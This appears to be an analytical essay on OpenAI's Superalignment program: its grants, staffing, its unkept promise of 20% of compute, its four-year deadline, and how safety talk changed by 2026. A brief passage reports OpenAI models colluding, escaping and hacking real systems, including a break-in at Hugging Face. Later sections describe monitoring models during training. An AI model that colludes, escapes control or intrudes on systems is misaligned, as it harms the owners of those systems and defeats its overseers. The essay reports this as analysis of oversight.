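The contrast with 2023 was plainest in the spring of 2026, when Farrow and Marantz asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing outcomes such as human extinction. A company representative asked what they meant and then said, "That's not, like, a thing." Tech Brew put the exchange next to the 2023 extinction warning in its summary of their findings. Mowshowitz had some sympathy for the representative, because "existential safety" is not a standard term, but thought anyone in that job should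 know what it means.

An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon responded that the company's alignment team still existed and was one of its largest research programs. Asked whether its members worked on existential safety under some other name, roon said they did so as much as the original Superalignment team had, and mentioned research on detecting deceptive behavior. If that is right, OpenAI continued the work after it was no longer willing to describe it in the terms it used in 2023.

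The same month, Nate Soares urged OpenAI to say outright that its work was horribly dangerous, adding that it was no longer 2023 and the company didn't have to "softpedal". Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI had softpedaled far less in 2023. Both could be right, since the public may have become more willing to hear about extinction while OpenAI, with more to lose, grew reluctant to talk about it.

The tone changed again in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model that month because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy. Most of that policy dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. In September, days after Astra's launch, Pachocki argued in an essay that labs had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep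 scaling at full speed for much longer. Zach Mink, of the newsletter The Rundown AI, noted that the essay set no numerical trigger for a pause.

The 2023 announcement did little to cause this second round of alarm. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) described OpenAI models that had secretly conspired with one another, escaped and hacked real systems. Events like these can make a danger a respectable subject without any research plan.

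### Did "tractable" make it sound routine?

Leike and Sutskever told prospective recruits that alignment was "a tractable machine learning problem". Some readers may have respected the subject only because this description made it sound like ordinary engineering, with job openings, progress metrics and a schedule. They could then take the research seriously while giving little weight to the risk of extinction.

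Miller had raised a similar worry in the comments on Aschenbrenner's essay, before the plan existed. Miller wrote that the belief that alignment is solvable gives citizens, politicians and journalists the impression that very smart people are making AI safe in ways that will probably work. In Miller's view, this belief creates "a credible illusion of a path towards safety" and encourages the industry to speed up. Miller doubts that alignment is possible even in principle, because people, companies and countries want incompatible things. Another commenter replied that this standard is too strict, since the outcome would still be acceptable for humans if a superintelligence did what almost any psychologically normal person wanted.

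Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from the idea that the problem can be solved. He wrote his essay to counter complacency, and compared the situation to February 2020, when scientists could have had a covid vaccine in six months if governments had launched a crash program. People rarely start a crash program for something they think is impossible, so some optimism is necessary.

Aschenbrenner in his March essay and OpenAI in its July announcement both called alignment solvable. But Aschenbrenner told readers that almost nobody was working on it, while OpenAI told them that a well-funded team led by a famous scientist had started. The announcement still gave machine learning engineers looking for a job a reason to join the work, but for other readers it removed the most alarming part of Aschenbrenner's argument.

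OpenAI's later language partly fits the objection. By the spring of 2026 the company had a large alignment department, and one of its spokesmen did not recognize the danger the original team had set out to prevent. But OpenAI had products to sell and investors to please, which gave it other reasons to stop talking about extinction. It might have stopped even if Leike and Sutskever had called the problem nearly hopeless.

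## Did they bring people and money into alignment research?

In July 2023 OpenAI told machine learning engineers that alignment was work they could do, and in December it offered outsiders grants to do some of it. The grants are the best evidence on newcomers, because OpenAI wanted to attract them and Leike later gave figures for the result. The other evidence is a few facts about OpenAI's own hiring and rough estimates of how many people and how much money are in the field.

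### The Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field". OpenAI kept the application simple and promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

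Like the July announcement, the offer came with a warning. It said superintelligence could arrive within ten years and called steering it one of the most important unsolved technical problems in the world. It also said there was plenty of "low-hanging fruit" for researchers. The money gave people who had never worried about superintelligence a reason to read the case for worrying.

In April 2024 Leike counted about 2,700 applications and 50 grants totaling $9,895,000. The median grant was $150,000, the same as one student's fellowship, and the average was about $198,000. Most recipients therefore got enough to pay for roughly one person for a year, and a few got much more.

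OpenAI funded about 1.9% of the applications, which is very low for this field. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, written around the time of the July announcement, gives higher rates for two other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, accepted 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another. The FTX Future Fund, which closed in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, accepted about 4%. If all 2,700 of OpenAI's applicants had asked for the minimum of $100,000, funding them would have cost $270 million, 27 times the program's budget.

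More than half the money went to projects that touched on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's judgments to imitate humans supervising a superhuman system. OpenAI had listed this topic first among the research it wanted to fund, and its Superalignment team published a paper on it the same month. Projects could cover several topics, so the recipients were not necessarily working on this one alone. But anyone who wanted the money had good reason to propose what OpenAI was already working on. The program gave newcomers a well-defined problem to start with, but it also tied much of the new research to one company's ideas about what would work.

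### Who were the 2,700?

The number of applications is large compared with the size of the field. Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimates that about 300 people, counted as full-time equivalents, did technical AI safety research in 2022. Even if each of them had applied once, about 2,400 applications would have come from other people, so OpenAI almost certainly reached people outside the established safety organizations.

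The applicants weren't necessarily new to the subject. Many academics study how models fail or what happens inside them without calling it AI safety, and a short form that could bring in $2 million is a good reason to describe existing work in new terms. Some people may have applied more than once. We can't tell from Leike's totals how many applicants, or how many of the 50 recipients, had never worked on alignment before, or who stayed in the field when the money ran out. Some unsuccessful applicants may have carried on without the money, and others may have decided that the field had no room for them.

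If every grant had brought one new full-time researcher into a field of 400, which is a generous assumption, the field would have grown by 12.5%. Stephen McAleese estimates that the number of technical researchers has grown by 21% a year since 2010, so the grants would have added about seven months of normal growth. The real figure is probably lower because some recipients must have been working on alignment already, although a large grant could have paid for several people.

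Some of the money might have reached researchers anyway. The US National Science Foundation had already announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Schmidt also later supported safety research without OpenAI. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of funders from summer 2026, records 27 safety grants worth $10 million from the foundation Schmidt Sciences in 2025.

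Still, $10 million was a lot of money for technical alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. For one year, OpenAI and Schmidt together gave outside researchers nearly as much. The grants are the clearest benefit traceable to the Superalignment program, because they carried its name and its team chose the topics.

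### New researchers or the same ones?

OpenAI's team grew less than its publicity might suggest. It had about 20 people in July 2023, and about 25 remained when OpenAI closed it the following May (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Aschenbrenner had counted about seven people working on aligning superhuman systems in March 2023, so most of the growth seems to have come before the public had heard of the team, though the counts of seven and 20 may not cover the same jobs. The team may also have hired more than five people after July, since the 25 excludes anyone who had already left. Kahn adds that OpenAI lost at least six other safety researchers, from various teams, in the months before the closing.

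Farrow and Marantz describe a Berkeley doctoral student who took leave to join OpenAI after Altman got in touch. Whether this added to alignment research depends on what the student would have done otherwise, and a student whom Altman approached about alignment had probably already shown an interest in it.

Leike acknowledged that the team also helped OpenAI keep people it already had. This benefited alignment research as a whole only if those people would otherwise have left for less useful work, such as building more capable models, rather than for the same research at a rival company.

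A researcher inside OpenAI has advantages. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a grant to outside researchers, says that companies like OpenAI can do alignment work that needs the newest models and a lot of compute. But it also says that the companies have no advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry, and that the field needs outsiders to explore ideas that may not fit any one organization's plans. By that reasoning, a good experimentalist might do more inside the company, while someone with an unusual theory might do more outside it.

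The company also decides what its employees work on. In May 2024 OpenAI told the remaining members of the team that it was moving them to other parts of the company. An AI company can't reassign the staff of an independent group, though such a group can lose its funding. Worried researchers who stay at OpenAI can argue for caution in meetings but are less free to do so in public. Keeping them may therefore have raised concern inside the company while leaving fewer well-informed critics outside it.

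### A fund that no AI company runs

In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that started with over £15 million. Transformer reported that the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said at the launch that alignment was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself. That is a reason to fund alignment research whether or not any company plans to automate it.

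UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after expert review. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, about four times the rate for the Fast Grants.

| | Fast Grants | Alignment Project, first round |
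|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 2,700 | over 800 |
| Projects funded | 50 | 60 |
| Success rate | 1.9% | at most 7.5% |
| Money | $9.9 million | about £27 million ($36 million) |
| Average grant | $198,000 | about £450,000 ($600,000) |

OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, or about a fifth. It joined in February 2026, after the institute had received and judged the applications, so its money went to projects that reviewers had already approved, and it had no say in the selection. At the average grant size, that money would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. Without OpenAI's money, the fund would still have been nearly three times as large as the Fast Grants. Evidently, a government could attract hundreds of applicants to alignment research without a company's plan to automate it.

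Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business were among the fund's first backers, along with Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Britain and Canada. Anthropic, too, is trying to automate alignment research, which may have made it more willing to contribute, but there is no evidence either way.

OpenAI attracted more than three times as many applications as the British fund with less than a third of the money. Its name may have appealed to people who would never have looked at a British government website. It also had a simple application form and offered fellowships to individual students, which makes the two totals hard to compare. The British fund arguably did more to widen the range of research. It supports, for example, two projects that don't depend on building an automated researcher. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics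 of rules and incentives to the control of AI. In the other, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford aim to make it easier to predict what a training run will produce.

But a public program can stop suddenly. A second funding round was due to open in the summer of 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

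### Did the field grow faster after July 2023?

Stephen McAleese estimates that technical AI safety grew from about 300 full-time researchers in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from about 100 to about 500. An earlier version of the estimate had predicted only 484 technical researchers for 2025, so something seems to have sped up the field's growth.

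Better counting may explain much of the difference. A rise from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of 26% a year. But in the 2025 data, the organizations that existed by the end of 2022 have about 400 technical staff, which suggests that the original 300 was too low. Starting from 400, growth is about 14% a year. That is probably too low, because the data include only one staff number for each organization, and some of those people joined after 2022. The long-run trend of 21% lies between the two estimates, so the totals are not good evidence that technical research sped up.

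The data also don't capture the rise and closing of OpenAI's Superalignment team, because they give OpenAI a single staff number, 15 technical safety researchers, and a starting date of 2016. They can show when people founded new organizations. This table groups the 2025 staff by the year their organization began. It leaves out organizations that have closed and counts Apart Research, which is listed twice, only once, at the larger of its two figures.

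| Organization founded in | Technical staff | Non-technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 110 | 26 |
| 2022 | 127 | 41 |
| 2023 | 136 | 88 |
| 2024 | 83 | 96 |
| 2025, to September | 24 | 11 |

Technical organizations founded in 2021 and 2022 have 237 staff in total, and those founded in 2023 and 2024 have 219. Newer organizations have had less time to hire, so interest in founding them may not have fallen, but there is no sign of a jump after OpenAI's announcement in July 2023. The largest organization founded in 2023 is the British institute, with 50 technical staff, and it grew out of a taskforce that already existed when OpenAI made its announcement.

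Non-technical work did grow, from 67 staff in the earlier pair of years to 184 in the later one. Of the 184, 85 work for government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and another 20 work for the campaign group Pause AI. ChatGPT and the public warnings of spring 2023 are more likely causes of this growth than a plan for automated alignment research, and the European office exists to apply a law that the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The plan may have helped campaigners by confirming that the danger was real, but it was supposed to bring people into technical research, where the numbers hardly changed.

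All these figures are rough. Stephen McAleese used an AI search tool to find organizations and estimated their staff from their websites. One commenter objected that this counts people at organizations that call themselves AI safety groups and misses many others, including academics and Chinese research institutes. Another, who worked at a Cambridge research center listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. If the Fast Grants mostly reached university researchers who never joined a safety organization, McAleese's count would miss them.

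It may miss even more people inside the AI companies. In a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI. Six months earlier, Stephen McAleese had put the number of technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at only 85 in total. The companies are unlikely to have hired the rest in six months, so most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of who works on safety.

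The share of company staff working on safety may have risen since 2023. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had 20 to 80 safety researchers that year, or 0.6% to 2.5% of their roughly 3,150 employees. The share in Olson's count is 3.4%, but a looser definition of safety work could account for the whole increase. If the share did rise, part of the increase came after OpenAI had closed the Superalignment team, when the company had far more users and products to protect.

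### More money, from another source

Spending has clearly risen. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022, and the safety teams of four AI companies cost roughly $32 million a year in 2023 (the estimate ranges from $19 million to $54 million). *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and forecasts about $1 billion for 2026. Even if these guesses are well off, the field's largest funder has increased its giving several times over, and the Fast Grants now look small by comparison.

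Little of this money is clearly for alignment. AI safety also includes policy, security and preventing misuse. In 2024, for example, Open Philanthropy gave only $12 million for technical alignment and oversight. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026, but its program also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

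It is also hard to credit the plans with the increase. Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had funded AI safety work for years before OpenAI announced Superalignment. Much of the new money is likely to come from people who got rich from AI. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public as planned. Only part of that would go to safety.

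Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much investors think those companies are worth. Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient, was one of two groups OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A plan to automate alignment could increase this kind of funding by persuading investors that the companies can keep growing safely. The donors who then fund safety research would have a financial reason to hope the plan works, and a pause like the one Shapira called for would probably reduce the value of the shares they give away.

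## What became of the promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power?

OpenAI also promised alignment research computing power that Farrow and Marantz, writing in The New Yorker, valued at potentially more than a billion dollars, about 100 times the budget of the Fast Grants. Leike called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The promise included a percentage, so it should have created pressure if plans can do so by giving outsiders something definite to check.

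OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on superintelligence alignment. The words "secured to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI had, or had on order, in July 2023. This limit matters a great deal because AI companies add compute so quickly. Many people took the promise to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, and the South China Morning Post reported in a headline that the work would use a fifth of the company's computing power.

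### How much was 20%?

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and its total then grew 2.5-fold each year, to 250, 625 and 1,562.5 units. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. If a unit-year is one unit running for a year, the company would have 2,537.5 unit-years to use over the four years. It could then understand its promise in at least three ways:

- It could give alignment a fifth of everything it had each year, as the headlines implied.
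- It could reserve 20 of its original 100 units for alignment and keep them there for all four years.
- It could treat 20 unit-years as a fixed allowance and spend 5 of them each year.

| Year | Total compute | A fifth of everything | 20 units reserved throughout | Allowance of 20 unit-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| Second | 250 | 50 (20%) | 20 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
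| Third | 625 | 125 (20%) | 20 (3.2%) | 5 (0.8%) |
| Fourth | 1,562.5 | 312.5 (20%) | 20 (1.3%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| All four | 2,537.5 | 507.5 (20%) | 80 (3.2%) | 20 (0.8%) |

OpenAI's wording could mean either reserving a fifth of the machines for four years or providing a fixed amount of computing time that runs out by July 2027. It rules out a fifth of all the company's compute. Alignment could therefore get 0.8% of OpenAI's compute, rather than the 20% a reader might have expected, without the company breaking its promise.

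The faster OpenAI's compute grows, the smaller the share of it that OpenAI has promised. If its compute tripled every year, the reservation would be 2% of the total over the four years and the allowance would be 0.5%. With no growth, they would be 20% and 5%.

The example also assumes that all the compute OpenAI had secured was already running, although the total included compute on order. If only half of the 100 units were running in the first year, reserving 20 would take 40% of what the company could use. The promise could have taken more than 20% of OpenAI's usable compute at the start and much less later.

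### What the team got

Even the Superalignment team did not know how much compute OpenAI had promised it. Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and one said there was never a clear way to calculate the figure. It might have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years with the bulk in the fourth.

OpenAI usually reviewed compute budgets every quarter. Researchers who needed more before the next review could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra time on the company's chips. Kahn's sources all said that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that the company's leaders routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when requests were refused. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among the others involved in the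 decisions.

The refusals suggest that the team could have used more computing power than it got. If the figure was low only because a team of about 25 people had too few experiments to keep a fifth of OpenAI's chips busy, the team would have had little reason to keep asking for more. It did publish some research, but one source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI's public promise of 20% did not secure the team's compute, and Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work at the company, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the loss of Sutskever was the main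 cause, the team's compute depended on his standing with Altman. If the shortage was there from the start, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the promise.

In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported that the team got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who had worked on or closely with the team. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

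In the example above, 1% to 2% of the first year's compute is 1 or 2 units, compared with 5 if the allowance were spent evenly. OpenAI's compute was probably growing while the team existed, but even 2% of the second year's 250 units is only just 5. The shortfall would be larger if the team's chips were older and the sources were counting chips rather than computing capacity.

OpenAI's best defense would be that it meant to deliver most of the compute at the end. This would have suited the plan, because Leike and Sutskever wanted vast amounts of compute to run automated researchers, which they first had to build. Giving the team 1% or 2% in the first year could then count as being on schedule. But waiting would also have made the promise less valuable. If OpenAI gave the team 2 units in each of the first three years, it would have 14 left to deliver in the fourth. That would not be the vast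 amount the plan called for, since it would be less than 1% of OpenAI's compute by then.

There is also no sign that OpenAI had such a schedule. According to Farrow and Marantz, Leike complained to Murati, who replied that the commitment had never been realistic and told him to stop pressing it. An executive who expected to deliver most of the compute later would more likely have asked him to wait. Mowshowitz was especially angry about this reply, because the promise had been OpenAI's own idea and other people had made decisions based on it. Some of them were presumably researchers choosing where to work, since Leike said the team helped OpenAI keep staff.

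Most of this evidence is anonymous. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares, which the company's exit agreements let it take back from former employees who criticized it. The two articles may not be independent, because the four people who spoke to The New Yorker may include some of the half dozen who spoke to Kahn. Leike, whom Farrow and Marantz interviewed by name, now works for a competitor. But the accounts agree that the team got far less than 20%. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, and no different figure from the company is known. The shortfall is well supported, but the figure of 1% to 2% is less certain.

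### What OpenAI told the senators

Two months after Kahn's article, Brian Schatz and four other US senators sent Altman a letter with 12 questions (U.S. Senate, 2024). The first question was about the compute promise, and later ones covered topics including cybersecurity, whistleblowers and outside testing. The senators cited OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article in a footnote.

The senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps the company was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was. This wording made it easy for OpenAI to avoid giving a number, because it had to give one only if it admitted that it was breaking its promise.

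They had also left out "secured to date", which made the promise look bigger, and written "AI safety" where OpenAI had written "superintelligence alignment", which made it easier to keep. AI safety can include stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, or checking a new model before its release. An AI company has to do much of this work anyway to sell its products.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31, about two weeks before the senators' deadline. He told them OpenAI was keeping its promise, which NDTV reported as 20% of its computing resources for safety-related research over several years. He added that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, not just for one team. In his answer on compute, he gave no figure for how much OpenAI had used so far. Altman made the same point online the next day, writing that OpenAI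 was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company.

Taken literally, Altman's post promised much more than the 2023 announcement, because it did not limit the 20% to compute secured by July 2023. In the example, the post's promise comes to more than 500 unit-years, compared with 20 or 80 for the announcement's. Altman introduced the figure with "as we said last july", so he probably meant to repeat the old promise. But someone who read only the post would reasonably have believed that a fifth of OpenAI's compute was going to safety.

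Critics objected that OpenAI had rewritten the promise after failing to keep it. They were right about the purpose of the compute, but OpenAI had a point about who was to receive it. In the 2023 announcement, Leike and Sutskever called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" and said they expected many teams to contribute. They promised the compute for a problem rather than to a particular team, so journalists overstated the promise when they wrote that all of it would go to the Superalignment team. OpenAI could have kept its word by giving some of the compute to other teams working on superintelligence.

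But the problem was specifically aligning superintelligence. The same announcement lists OpenAI's other safety work, including the safety of current models, misuse, bias and disinformation, and describes the new team's work as additional. If all of this counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet the target by relabeling what it was already doing. If other teams had been using large amounts of compute to study superintelligence alignment, Kwon could have answered the critics by telling the senators that.

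The senators did not get a number, and the next letter from Congress was about other things. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman a week after Kwon's reply. They cited the reply several times and asked for details of an anonymous hotline, the employee handbook, OpenAI's safety reviews and Altman's personal investments. They wanted to know whether whistleblowers at OpenAI needed more protection and whether the government should provide it.

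### A different 20%

OpenAI does not appear to have published an accounting of the promise since then. An accounting would have to give the amount of compute the company had secured by July 2023, how much of that it has used for superintelligence alignment, and which teams used it. Without the starting amount, outsiders can't work out what 20% of it would be, so they would have nothing to compare with OpenAI's current alignment compute even if the company disclosed it.

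In August 2026, OpenAI published another 20% figure, unrelated to its 2023 promise. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system for monitoring models during training and testing. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute that runs the models. OpenAI explains what this figure is a percentage of, which it did not do for the 2023 promise. It gives no share for alignment research, writing only that it is continuing to "invest aggressively".

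If monitoring counts as a safety effort, OpenAI could keep the broader version of its promise without running any experiments on how to align superintelligence. Suppose that in the example's fourth year, the company monitors 100 of its 1,562.5 units (6.4%), and this takes another 20 units. After a year, the monitoring has used 20 unit-years, the entire allowance for all four years. OpenAI has not said that it counts monitoring toward the 20%, but Altman's post doesn't exclude it.

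OpenAI introduced the monitoring in response to the Hugging Face break-in and the warning signs about Astra, not to keep a promise. The company accepted delays to its most advanced research, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Evidently its leaders can find a lot of compute for safety when they see an immediate danger. A shortage of chips therefore can't fully explain why the Superalignment team got so little, although OpenAI also had far fewer chips in 2023.

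### Did the number put pressure on OpenAI?

The percentage made the story easier to tell, and OpenAI would have faced fewer questions if it had promised only "substantial resources". Researchers at many companies complain that they don't have enough computing power, but a journalist can do little with that complaint without something to compare it with. Kahn could compare what the team got with what OpenAI had announced. Quartz repeated the findings, the senators asked about them first, and The New Yorker returned to the subject almost two years later. Tech Brew then used the contrast between 20% and 1% to 2% as an example of how OpenAI's safety commitments had weakened.

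OpenAI also felt that it had to respond. Kwon could have told the senators that the company had changed its plans, but instead insisted that the promise still stood, and Altman then repeated this in public. So the company was under some pressure, and critics now have a more recent statement to quote.

None of this shows that alignment researchers got more compute. While the Superalignment team existed, its leaders could remind executives of a public promise, but the executives still refused their requests. Kahn's article appeared four days after Leike resigned, when OpenAI had already told the team it was closing, and the senators' letter came two months later. Outside pressure could not have helped the team because almost nobody outside OpenAI knew it was short of compute.

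Publicity can sometimes change what OpenAI does, as it did with the company's exit agreements. After the news site Vox reported on their terms in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed, and within days the company told former employees it was releasing them from the ban on criticism. Kwon later promised the senators that OpenAI would not enforce such agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other.

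Journalists exposed the exit agreements and the missing compute in the same month. OpenAI changed the agreements, but as far as outsiders can tell, it changed only how it described the compute promise. One likely reason is that letting former employees speak was embarrassing but cheap, while a fifth of the 2023 compute was worth perhaps a billion dollars, and OpenAI's product teams wanted the same chips. Another is that former employees could check whether the company had released them from their agreements, but nobody outside OpenAI could see which team was using which chips. The agreements also helped to hide the shortage, because they gave the people who knew about it a financial reason to keep quiet.

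The promise might still have got the team more compute than it would otherwise have received, but nobody has published evidence that it did. A rough calculation suggests that the compute the team received was not trivial. If a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured was worth $1 billion over four years, then 1% to 2% of the total for ten months was worth roughly $10 million to $20 million, at least as much as the Fast Grants. But OpenAI already had an alignment team before the announcement, and that team would have needed compute in any case, so only compute beyond what it would have received anyway counts as a benefit of the promise.

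OpenAI's failure to deliver the compute is also weaker evidence about AI than a failure of the research would be. Kahn wrote that the findings called into question whether people should trust OpenAI's other public commitments. Someone could accept that without worrying more about superintelligence, because a company can break a promise whether the problem is easy or hard. If the team's research falls short, optimists can even blame the shortage of compute and say that automated alignment might have worked with the full 20%.

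Distrust can still make people more willing to demand binding rules. Ladish had taken the promised compute as a strong sign that OpenAI was serious, and anyone who did the same now has reason to doubt the next such promise. This affects every developer that wants credit for a plan to align its future systems, because every such plan depends on the company giving compute to safety when its other teams badly want it.

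A company that wanted people to believe such a promise could make it much easier to check by stating an amount in chip-hours or dollars for each quarter, naming the kinds of research that count, and letting an outside auditor compare the plan with the company's usage records. The auditor would only have to publish whether the researchers got the promised compute, not the size of the company's data centers. OpenAI already reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, so an auditor could have noticed the shortfall by the end of 2023, when the team still existed.

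## Do public deadlines put pressure on anyone?

Outsiders can check OpenAI's research goal more easily than its compute promise, which they could not check without knowing how much compute the company had started with. In July 2023 OpenAI said it aimed to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years. That deadline falls in mid-2027, about seven months from now.

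### Why four years?

Leike told Filan that the "core technical challenges" were to find general methods for aligning a superintelligence with a set of human values. By superintelligence he meant a system vastly smarter than people that could work with many copies of itself. Building an automated alignment researcher was only a step toward that goal, and the team also had to use it to solve the larger problem within the four years.

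Leike wanted a goal that was ambitious but felt achievable, and one that would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. Four years was long enough to plan for and short enough to give the team some urgency. Working back from the end, he described rough milestones:

- By mid-2025 the team would know which techniques could make an automated researcher trustworthy, and most of the remaining work would be engineering.
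- By mid-2026 it would have mostly finished the automated researcher, provided AI models were capable enough.
- By mid-2027 it would have used that researcher to solve the core problems.

This schedule left the hardest part for the last year, which makes sense only if automated researchers are extremely fast. Leike imagined them doing thousands of years' worth of work every week.

Leike's 85% estimate was the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence, and he gave no figure for doing it by 2027. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the chance at 15%. Leike replied that the market was about success within four years, which could be much harder. The two numbers come from different sources, but someone who believed both would think there was a 70% chance that the plan would succeed only after its deadline. Success that late would be worth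 much less if superintelligence arrived first.

Leike was optimistic partly because RLHF, the training method based on human ratings, had worked so well. He thought it might well fail when he began working on it. He didn't expect it to align superintelligence, but he reasoned that since its failure would have been bad news about alignment, its success was good news.

The date was also flexible. OpenAI had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found it wasn't smart enough to help much. If models were still too weak after four years, Leike said, the project would take longer "for the best reasons", because the danger would be further away too. If AI progressed faster than expected, the team would have to change its plan. That is a sensible way to run a research project, but it means a missed date would not necessarily be a failure.

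### What would have counted as success?

Leike and Sutskever wrote in a footnote to OpenAI's announcement that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community with evidence and arguments. They also hoped that, if they did not reach "a very high level of confidence" in their solutions, their findings would let OpenAI and the community "plan appropriately".

One strength of this test is that uncertainty counts as failure, so OpenAI couldn't pass just because nobody had proved its methods wrong. Another is that outsiders have a say. Leike told Filan that people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe, so the team had to convince other scientists and have independent auditors check its work.

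But the "machine learning and safety community" has no membership list and no way to vote. It presumably includes both LeCun, who doubted that anyone "solves" safety, and people who think alignment is close to impossible. When Filan brought up experiments that rely on experts to check an AI system's answers, Leike objected that alignment researchers might be wrong and "don't agree about so many things". If researchers can't agree on how to grade a research task, they are unlikely to agree that someone has solved superintelligence alignment.

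The fallback is even vaguer, since planning appropriately could mean anything from hiring more researchers to halting AI development. Filan asked what would happen if capable models arrived on time but oversight or interpretability proved harder than expected. Leike said the team would have to tell the public that it had not achieved its goal. It might then try to get more time or change its approach, depending on the state of the world. He conceded that this was "a pretty high-level answer".

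Leike, who helped set the deadline, also said that failure would be useful evidence, because experts disagreed so much about how hard alignment was. This is close to the argument that a missed deadline can raise urgency.

He was more worried about an unclear result. If everyone agreed that a system was unsafe, nobody would release it. But suppose a company is fairly sure that its system is aligned, a few experts still have doubts, and every week of delay costs a billion dollars. The company waits while the experts run more tests and find nothing conclusive. The pressure to release grows each week, and OpenAI's footnote gives no rule for when the experts have had long enough.

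### Who would pay for missing it?

A deadline puts pressure on a company if someone is responsible for meeting it, other people can tell whether the company has met it, and missing it has consequences.

Leike and Sutskever put their names to the goal, and Leike told Filan that "we are accountable" to it. Both have since left OpenAI, which closed their team more than a year before the first milestone. OpenAI published the announcement as a company, so it could still report on the goal in 2027, but Leike, who promised to tell the public about a failure, now works for a competitor.

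The milestones would have been easier to check than the final goal. In mid-2025, for example, the team could have published the techniques it meant to rely on and let other researchers look for flaws in them. But Leike described these milestones only in an interview, and OpenAI's announcement included none.

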